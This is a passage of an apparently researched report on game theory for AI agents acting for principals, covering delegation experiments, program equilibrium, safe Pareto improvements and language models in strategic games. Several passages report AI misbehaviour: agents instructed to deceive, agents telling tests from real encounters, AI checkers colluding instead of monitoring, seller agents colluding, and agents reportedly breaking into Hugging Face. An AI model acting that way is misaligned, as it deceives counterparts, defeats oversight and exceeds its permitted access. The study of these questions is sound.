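Partial visibility may not be enough. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that any noise in how the second mover observes the first mover's choice can remove the advantage of going first. The working-paper version of *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) mentions this result in connection with hidden contracts. If everyone confidently expects a particular contract, a rival who sees signs of a different one will attribute them to error and carry on as before, so the owner gains nothing by offering a different contract.

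An AI agent's equivalent of a contract is mostly its prompt, which is usually secret, plus any training the principal has paid for. If Katz is right, a private prompt that tells an agent to be tougher than its principal's interests warrant will usually cost the principal money. Secrecy would help the two quantity-setting owners, who would go back to earning 16 each, but hurt the two price-setting owners. Either price-setting owner could earn about 253 instead of 252 by secretly telling its agent to undercut, and once both did so they would be back at 242. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the firms can see of each other's instructions to say which equilibrium applies, or even whether delegation raises or lowers profits.

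Fershtman and Judd argue that each owner would want its own manager's incentives to be public. They also expect managers to learn one another's true incentives through repeated play, because contracts last a long time. The second argument looks weaker for prompts, which a firm can rewrite in a minute. A firm could also publish one prompt and run another. Rivals might have more trust in something slow or expensive to change, such as a specially trained model or a long-term contract with one supplier. Verifiable instructions could also support cooperation, which Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai studied in *Observable Contracts* in 1991. The scope for cooperation becomes much broader if agents can read each other's code.

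### Experiments with human delegates

Delegates can affect a game even when they don't commit anyone to anything. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder can accept the division or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In the textbook equilibrium, the responder accepts almost any amount, but real responders often turn down offers they consider unfair.

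Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Responders may have been less inclined to punish an unfair proposer because refusing the offer would also hurt the delegate, a possibility Huck and colleagues mention. The theory of commitment doesn't explain the larger share, because the proposer moves first anyway and needs no delegate to make an offer binding.

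Using a delegate reduced responders' share when the proposer could not observe the arrangement. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to a belief that delegates are more willing to accept tough offers. They note that Fershtman and Kalai had worked out conditions under which even unobserved delegation can change the outcome of an ultimatum game. But these results came from how people viewed a delegate, which a payoff table listing only money leaves out.

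Huck, Müller and Normann tested the theory of managers' bonuses directly, using 72 students in Berlin. Their market was a scaled-up version of the quantity example, with 60 instead of 12 and a bonus of 12 instead of 2.4. In each firm, one student was the owner and another was the manager. The owner chose between a plain contract, which rewarded profit, and the equilibrium contract, which added the sales bonus. Everyone in the market then saw both contracts, and each manager chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. The market ran for 15 "years".

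The experiment had three versions. In the first, the same two firms met throughout, and managers chose output four times a year. In the second, firms met a new rival each year, but managers still chose output four times a year. In the third, firms also met a new rival each year, but managers chose output only once a year. Huck and colleagues added the third version after the theory had done badly in the second, to test the theory under the conditions most favorable to it.

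Owners chose the equilibrium contract in only 17.8%, 16.1% and 26.7% of cases respectively. In the first two versions, they chose it less often over time. In the second version, all 12 owners chose the plain contract in each of the last five years.

Ordinary cooperation between the owners could explain part of this, because in theory they faced a prisoner's dilemma. But the plain contract was more popular than cooperation usually is. Huck and colleagues cite earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people cooperated about 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with a fixed one, and in which cooperation declined over time. The better explanation is in the profits that owners actually earned, which the working paper by Huck and colleagues reports:

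| Owner's contract / rival's contract | Theory | Same rival | New rival yearly, four decisions | New rival yearly, one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / plain | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Bonus / plain | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Plain / bonus | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Bonus / bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, an owner gains 50 by offering the bonus if the rival doesn't, and 30 if the rival does. In practice, offering it left the owner worse off by 15 to 123 if the rival didn't and by 19 to 30 if the rival did, so the plain contract was the dominant strategy in all three versions.

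The theory failed because managers with different contracts did not produce the amounts it predicted. The manager with the plain contract was predicted to make 16 units but made between 20.6 and 23.0 on average. The manager with the bonus was predicted to make 28 but averaged between 23.9 and 26.3. Part of the plain managers' extra output was a sensible reply to a cautious rival, since a plain manager earned most by making 20 when the rival made 24. But making more than 20 was never worthwhile, whatever the rival made, so plain managers who did so gave up some of their own pay. Huck and colleagues interpret this as plain managers punishing aggressive rivals because they disliked earning less than someone else.

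The theory predicts the owners' choice from what the managers would do after every possible pair of contracts, including pairs that should never occur in equilibrium. Game theorists call this subgame perfection. A mistake about one of those pairs was enough to reverse the prediction. The older Cournot prediction, which ignores delegation, did better. When both contracts were plain, as they usually were, total output averaged 37.3, 37.0 and 42.2 in the three versions, compared with the Cournot prediction of 40.

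This may not apply to AI agents, because they may not resent a rival's higher pay. *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly* (Du, Ye and Heywood, 2013) studied a market with one owner who wanted profit and another who wanted to maximise social welfare. The weight that owners put on sales matched the equilibrium only when they had a robot manager. People may be able to work out the first stage if the agents reliably play the second as the theory says. Language models are harder to predict than a simple robot, so this doesn't settle how people would choose among them. Huck and colleagues also tested only firms with identical costs, and suggest that the theory might predict better where firms differ and some inequality is unavoidable.

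### The agent design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, apply the same two-stage reasoning to AI agents but summarize the second stage with a single payoff for each principal. In their agent design game, each principal i chooses from a set of available agents A_i, which can differ in their underlying model, prompt, tools or training. The agents interact after every principal has chosen. The payoff u_i(a₁, …, a_n) is what principal i can expect from that interaction, minus the cost of building and running the agent.

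The main example is a contract negotiation. The first principal chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the value of the deal. The tool also increases it somewhat, but shifts bargaining power to the second principal. The first principal's payoff is listed first.

| | First: expensive | First: cheap |
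|---|---|---|
| Second: expensive, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second: cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second: expensive, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second: cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is the first principal's dominant choice, and the cheap model with the tool is the second's. The only equilibrium gives them 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would have done better with expensive models and no tool, receiving 3.91 and 4.23, or 8.14 in total. Each agent may serve its principal perfectly well. The loss comes from the principals' choice of agents, and making either agent more faithful wouldn't remove it.

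The most direct remedy is for the platform hosting the negotiation to ban the tool. Both principals then choose the cheap model and receive 4.62 and 3.85. Their total of 8.47 is the highest in the table, but the second principal gets slightly less than the 3.90 it had before, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban. The first principal gains 0.72 and could easily cover the second's loss of 0.05 if there were a way to pay it. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a ban also requires control over the tools, and that banning useful ones can hold back innovation or encourage people to get around the rules.

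They call any party that changes the game in this way a mediator, and they illustrate gentler methods with a second example. Two principals must choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. The first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both choose language, the payoffs are reversed if both choose the structured format, and each gets −2 if their choices differ. The game has two equilibria in which the choices match and a third in which both principals randomise, often fail to match, and have a combined expected payoff of only about 1.8.

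A mediator could promise the first principal 6 if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language then becomes dominant for the first principal, the second follows, and the mediator never has to pay. Alternatively, the mediator could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. This is called a correlated equilibrium. A platform that knows more than the principals, for example about what users want, can also influence their designs by choosing what information to release.

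The revised paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026), adds a case with measured results for 13 language models. Restricting both sides to one company's models raised total welfare by about 11%, but only because the restriction also excluded one outdated model from that company. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction.

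*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) finds that adding to the choice of AI delegates can greatly change equilibrium payoffs in bargaining, trade and persuasion. A company may even benefit from releasing an agent that nobody ends up using, because its availability leads a regulator to choose different rules. If so, a forecaster needs to know which agents people could have used, as well as which they do use, to work out the equilibrium.

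### What principals would have to know

Madmon and Tennenholtz assume that principals are rational, care only about their expected payoff and choose the best agent given what the others choose. Principals therefore need to know a good deal about the payoff table. In the contract example they need to know less than usual, because each has a dominant strategy, but the second principal still has to notice that the tool is worth having.

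Against a cheap model, the tool raises the payoff from 3.85 to 3.90. If payoffs from individual negotiations have a standard deviation of 1, telling that difference from chance would take about 3,200 negotiations with the tool and 3,200 without it. A principal who tried each version a hundred times could easily conclude that the tool wasn't worth using. The outcome would then be the same as under the ban, with a total of 8.47 instead of 7.80. Raising the tool's price by 0.06 would have the same effect. Although the equilibrium is unique and both strategies are strictly dominant, the welfare forecast depends on a difference that most principals couldn't measure.

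Real tables are also much larger. If each side can choose among ten models, ten prompts and four sets of tools, it has 400 possible agents, and there are 160,000 pairs to evaluate. A new model that both sides can use adds 33,600 pairs. No firm will fill in such a table by experiment, and suppliers' benchmark scores don't measure how an agent will do against a particular opponent.

Principals may learn which agents work without knowing the table. The owners in Berlin were given the payoffs for every combination of outputs, but they couldn't know in advance how managers would react to different contracts. Most still ended up with the contract that paid best in practice. In that sense, equilibrium reasoning about the owners failed with the theoretical payoffs but did quite well with the measured ones. However, those owners had the same two options for all 15 rounds. A firm choosing among AI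 agents has many more, and both its options and its rivals' agents may change before it has learned much.

People may also want things from an agent that aren't in the table. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played three-person bargaining games with a language model available as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them more control, although groups earned the most on average when the delegate was available. This doesn't prove that anyone chose against their own interests, because a group's average can differ from the payoff of the person choosing. But if people will give up some money to keep control, a forecast based on money alone will overestimate how often they send an agent.

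## What if agents can read each other's code, or are copies of one model?

The textbook Nash forecast assumes that players choose separately and can't see one another's strategies, and software can break both assumptions. A rival who knows a manager's contract still has to work out what the manager will do, but a rival facing a software agent may be able to read its decision procedure. Two firms may also use the same model, which is a bit like hiring the same manager without knowing it.

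### Cooperation between identical programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the others' text before it moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this program-submission game, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

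In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and the players get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

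The table adds two simpler programs that ignore the opponent's text.

| | Second submits matching program | Second submits "always cooperate" | Second submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submits matching program | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First submits "always cooperate" | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First submits "always defect" | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The matching program never earns less than "always defect", and it earns more when it plays against a copy of itself. But if both players submit "always defect", neither gains by switching alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the new one.

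Many other outcomes are equilibria too. Tennenholtz defines each player's threat point as the most that player can get when everyone else tries to hold it down:

v_i = min over s_−i of max over s_i of u_i(s_i, s_−i).

In this prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1 for both players. He proves that any combination of strategies, pure or mixed, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least its threat point. The players can build such an equilibrium by all submitting the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If one player's program text differs from the rest, the other programs carry out the punishment listed for that player.

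For example, the first player could always cooperate while the second cooperates only 60% of the time. The first then gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first player does much worse than the second, but would get at most 1 with any other program. The folk theorem for repeated games allows a similarly wide range of outcomes, but it requires patient players and many rounds. With readable programs, one round is enough. An analyst who forecasts a program equilibrium can say only that neither player will get less than 1, and that average welfare will be between 1, the worst equilibrium, and 2, the best achievable outcome.

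### Programs that don't need an exact match

Exact matching would often fail, because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two texts different. Two firms that both wanted to cooperate would defect if their programmers wrote the same idea in different code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the arrangement fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

One repair is to have programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed this approach using the logic of provability. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a later version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate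 with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because no valid proof shows that a defector will cooperate.

Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". A proof of it would make it true, because DupocBot cooperates when it finds such a proof, and the system can prove this from the code. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

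Oesterheld's own fix is simpler. His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the ε case eventually comes up at some level and ends the chain. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

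Suppose a player faces this program and submits one that cooperates with probability p. In the prisoner's dilemma above, its expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best response. With ε at 5%, a player who always defects gets 1.1 instead of 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program only has to run the opponent's code, so it also works when that code is hard to interpret.

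All these constructions assume that the code a player shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about each other. They prove that if every player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is again mutual defection. A firm makes this kind of hidden change when it publishes one prompt and runs another. It can also do so when the other side can only test its agent in advance, if the agent can tell a test from the real encounter.

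Duclaux and colleagues also looked at which equilibrium players might reach when they can see everything. They used eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got −1. The equilibria fell into three groups, in which players got 2, 1.5 or 0 each. In the group that paid 1.5, players mixed between programs and both cooperated with probability 11/18. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population they sampled became fully cooperative, as did 97.5% of populations when they used ten programs. This suggests that visible code favours the cooperative equilibrium, but the researchers chose the programs, and firms' own programs may be quite different.

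Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Their main concern is that AI systems meant to check one another's work might collude instead.

### Better instructions without a forecast

Players who can make binding commitments still have to choose one of the many possible outcomes. Agreeing is fairly easy in a prisoner's dilemma, because both players expect mutual defection otherwise. In chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then there is no deal that both prefer to playing without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that folk theorems don't help resolve this disagreement.

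In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for new instructions that are sure to leave every principal at least as well off as the old ones, without having to predict what the agents would have done under the old ones. They call this a safe Pareto improvement.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each sends a representative to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. Raising an army is therefore dominant, and by default both countries do it. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

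Suppose both countries tell their representatives to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. In the table, the countries are the principals and the representatives are the agents.

| What the agents do | Principals' payoffs by default (armed) | Agents' payoffs under new instructions (unarmed) | Principals' payoffs under new instructions (unarmed) |
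|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. The size of the gain depends on how likely a clash is, but the countries don't need to know that likelihood. In the equilibrium where each agent demands the desert with probability 1/4, the demands clash one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

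The countries have deliberately given their agents the wrong goals, as the owners who paid sales bonuses did. But an owner offers a bonus to change how the rival's manager responds, while a safe Pareto improvement works only if the agents' responses stay the same.

A forecaster can use this to compare two sets of instructions without predicting the result of either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to choosing between games in general, such as different market designs, when each has several equilibria.

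Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the agents. First, agents never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play games with the same payoff structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names. Names can matter to people, as Schelling showed with focal points (choices that stand out for reasons unrelated to payoffs), but Oesterheld and Conitzer set such context aside. A language model might well be more cautious about a "war" than about a "clash of unarmed demands" with the same payoffs, so anyone relying on the second assumption should test it first.

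The instructions must also be visible, binding and conditional. A country that disarmed alone could end up with −5. Each country therefore tells its agent to follow the new instructions only if the other side's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can make any safe Pareto improvement a program equilibrium if default play gives each principal at least its threat point.

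But each country has a reason to cheat. An unarmed demand is always better than no demand under the countries' own payoffs, so either would gain by secretly telling its agent that a clash does no harm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that catching this requires seeing clearly how the agent makes its decisions. They propose that the players first promise to turn each possible outcome of a symbolic "token" game into particular real moves, and then play that game. Outsiders can then check the real moves against the promise.

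Their 2026 paper adds payments to these token games. In one example, two players of chicken earn 6 in total unless neither swerves and they crash, in which case they lose 18 in total. They agree to play a token game instead and always take one of the safe outcomes in the real one. They also sell an outsider a contract under which they pay 24 if the token game ends in a crash. If each player refuses to swerve with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested payments between the players on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. These payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger.

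A game may have several safe improvements that favour different principals, so they still face some of the bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, also warns in a research agenda that principals may make tougher demands if they expect conflict to do little harm. That would give the other side less reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead describes programs that first work out what their original demands would lead to and renegotiate only if the result is wasteful. The Center says this can make participation worthwhile for each side, but only under assumptions about what the sides believe and can verify.

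### Language models with visible code

Most of this theory concerns programs that people designed for the purpose. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or meaningful class names, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the other names too. Models have improved a lot since, so reading simple strategies is unlikely to be the main obstacle now.

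Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play ten rounds against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs in turn, and saw its opponent's program and the results before writing the next one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff without deception, some to do so using deception where it helped, and some just to maximise it. All three types did best against the non-deceptive agents. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the non-deceptive ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

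The agents' first programs analysed the opponent's code the most, and later ones did so much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. The agents still responded to what their opponents had written, and only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. Their behaviour looks more like cooperation in repeated games than like Tennenholtz's equilibrium, and it doesn't show what they would do in a single encounter. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement-learning agents failed to reach cooperative equilibria even though they were transparent to each other.

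Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied an evolutionary model to the average payoffs to see which type of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. So agents built on the same model, with the same three sets of instructions, had different long-run results in two games that both reward mutual restraint.

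Safe Pareto improvements may be harder for models than conditional cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that models were mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even when given plenty of background material, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

### One model, many players

Agents may be linked even if they can't see each other's code, because a few companies' models advise many people. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats these companies as the real players. In its model, each company advises a large population of clients, who play the same game in many separate encounters and follow the company's advice. The company tries to maximise its clients' total payoff.

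Suppose each provider advises only one side, such as buyers or sellers. Shaki and colleagues prove that in a game played once, the overall pattern of play in equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and that every Nash equilibrium of the original game can arise this way. This is because a provider's clients never meet each other, so what is best for them in total is also best for each of them. Nash equilibrium therefore still predicts play even if a single model advises every buyer in a market.

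It can fail if a provider advises both sides. In one of their examples, two players lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One provider advises 90% of the players on each side, and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them all to defect. The average losses are

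large provider's clients: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3

small provider's clients: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Without shared advice, everyone would defect and lose 4. With it, both groups lose less, but clients of the more popular model lose more than the others. Any one of that model's clients could cut its loss from 2.3 to 0.4 by ignoring the advice or changing provider. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients do neither and leave switching to later work. They also note that today's models typically aim to help the individual user, so the example describes a possible future more than the present market.

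A larger share can sometimes be an advantage. In a game that rewards players for siding with the majority, the larger provider's clients did better. In another, where a prize went to groups of exactly four, the provider with 40% of the players did better than those with 50% and 10%. If the game is repeated, almost any feasible payoffs that give each provider more than its threat point can arise in an approximate equilibrium, so the forecast again covers a very wide range of outcomes.

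The providers in this model coordinate their clients deliberately, but copies of one AI model can act alike without any coordination. In the version of the route game with heavier congestion, two identical cars with the same information and no independent source of randomness will always pick the same road, and each will do worse than in any of the game's equilibria.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes this kind of conformity in experiments with its Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with programs that tried 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and the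 system accepted 117 jobs.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered their overall rewards. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so a standard forecast could correctly predict what the agents did at that moment, but not that they would all do it at once. If agents slip into defection independently, most of them are still cooperating at any given time. In the earlier game with options A, B and C, shared slips did far more harm than independent ones, and copies of one model seem likely to share slips.

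Similar behaviour can also help the agents involved, and sometimes their principals. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, sellers' agents colluded. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that in 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which is hard to explain if each pursued only its own payoff.

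Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. It suggests, as one remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, though whether this works depends on their instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

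## Do people and language models play the equilibrium in simple games?

Many of the forecasts so far assume that players will play one of a game's equilibria. The most direct test is to give them a small game, show them every payoff and see what they choose. Experimenters have done this with people since 1950, and the results are a useful baseline for language models, which learned from human writing.

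### How people play

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) describes an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran on the day they heard about Nash's proof. Two people played a prisoner's dilemma 100 times and cooperated a fair amount. Nash objected that the 100 rounds made up one large game, so the experiment didn't test his prediction for a single round.

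Goeree and Holt avoided this problem by having students play each game only once, for money. For each type of game, they found one version that Nash equilibrium predicted well and another, with different payoffs, that it predicted badly.

One of their games was the traveller's dilemma, this time with claims from 180 to 300 cents and a penalty that the player with the higher claim paid to the other. As with the two suitcases, each player gains by undercutting the other by a cent, so for any penalty above 1 cent the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

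Fifty students played the game with a penalty of 180 and again with a penalty of 5. With the large penalty, almost 80% of them claimed the minimum of 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. In a repeated version with claims from 80 to 200 and a penalty of 5, the average claim rose with practice, from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth.

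The penalty matters because it affects how much a player loses by not undercutting the other. Against someone who claims 300, the best reply is 299. Claiming 300 instead gives up 4 cents when the penalty is 5, but 179 cents when it is 180. Players with the small penalty also did well by ignoring the equilibrium, since two people who both claimed 300 got 300 cents each instead of the 180 they would have got at equilibrium.

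Goeree and Holt also used matching pennies, in which the row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. In the basic version, Row gets 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise. Column gets 40 cents when Row gets 80, and 80 cents when Row gets 40. Each player needs to be unpredictable, so in equilibrium both choose at random.

Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's payoff for Top-Left. In theory, this should change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top, because Row's odds have to leave Column with no preference between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs are the same.

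| Row's prize for Top-Left | Row plays Top: equilibrium | Row plays Top: people | Column plays Left: equilibrium | Column plays Left: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players went for the larger prize, and column players seem to have expected it. The equilibrium prediction was therefore roughly right about Column's choices and badly wrong about Row's. Its predicted payoffs were also too low for both players. With the prize of 320, it predicts an average of 75 cents for Row and 60 for Column, but random pairs of players choosing at the rates in the table would average about 84 and 73.

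People also differ from one another. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games. The 121 games ranged from prisoner's dilemmas to games in which cooperating is the dominant strategy, and the visitors cooperated 48% of the time. The original researchers sorted them into types: 30% tried to come out ahead of the other player, 21% avoided the worst outcome, 20% aimed for the best one, 17% always cooperated and 12% followed no clear rule. None of these types consistently played the Nash equilibrium.

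### Modelling imperfect players

Economists have two main ways to describe such behaviour. One limits how many steps ahead players think, and the other lets them make mistakes.

Rosemarie Nagel studied the number of steps in 1995 with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so a good guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, a better guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is the equilibrium. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, and a level-k player responds to opponents one level lower:

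a_k = p^k × a_0.

Here a_k is the guess at level k, p is the fraction (2/3 in this case) and a_0 is the level-0 guess, usually 50.

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reports human guesses in a two-player version. On average, 168 students guessed 34.73 and 130 experts at economics and psychology conferences guessed 21.72, close to levels 1 and 2 respectively. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose, but only 11.9% of the students and 37.7% of the experts chose 0.

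The 11–20 game is another way to count the steps. Each player asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and gets that many, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. In equilibrium, the most common requests are 15 and 16, at 25% each. People most often asked for 17 in the 2012 results that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses as a benchmark. A player gets to 17 by starting at 20 and undercutting by one three times.

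The other approach is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the usual version, player i chooses action a with probability

P_i(a) = exp(λU_i(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU_i(b)).

U_i(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a, given how often the other players actually choose each of their actions. The sum runs over all of i's actions. The number λ is the player's precision. When λ is zero, the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, the player's choices approach a best response. Players in this model make mistakes, but they have correct beliefs about how often others make them.

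The two self-driving cars from the start of the report show what this means for welfare. If each takes the autobahn (route A) with probability p, the other can expect 6 − 3p from the autobahn and 2p from the beachfront road, a difference of 6 − 5p. The formula then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(6 − 5p))).

With a precision of 1, each car takes the autobahn with a probability p of about 0.85. Both cars take the autobahn about 72% of the time, they split up 25% of the time, and both take the beachfront 2% of the time. Average welfare is 8p − 5p², or about 3.19, compared with 3 in the Nash equilibrium.

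Mistakes raise the average at any precision above about 0.14, though cars that chose completely at random would average only 2.75. In the version with a passenger who prefers the beach, the same mistakes raise the two passengers' average from 2 to about 2.3.

Quantal response also accounts for the traveller's dilemma, because it has players make mistakes more often when those mistakes lower their payoff less. Goeree and Holt report that claims in the later rounds of the repeated version were close to its predictions. But λ has to be estimated from data, and the predictions also depend on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, but doesn't change the Nash equilibrium.

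### Models that don't randomise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they might be well suited to mixed strategies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested this in November with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models are recent, though the companies behind the first three have more capable ones. Each model played three versions of matching pennies. Two had the same payoff ratios as Goeree and Holt's first two versions, and the third had a ratio in between. Foster varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

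When the largest prize was for Top-Left, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row if they reasoned before answering. People chose it 96% of the time. When Row's prizes were equal, the models' choices split evenly because of the order of the actions in the prompt. The three commercial models picked whichever action came first in at least 348 of 360 replies, and Foster had put Top first half the time.

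The models' replies often included the theory. In the sample that Foster read, Haiku worked out the equilibrium odds in all 20 of its replies as Column, then argued for one definite action. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, wrote in one reply that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

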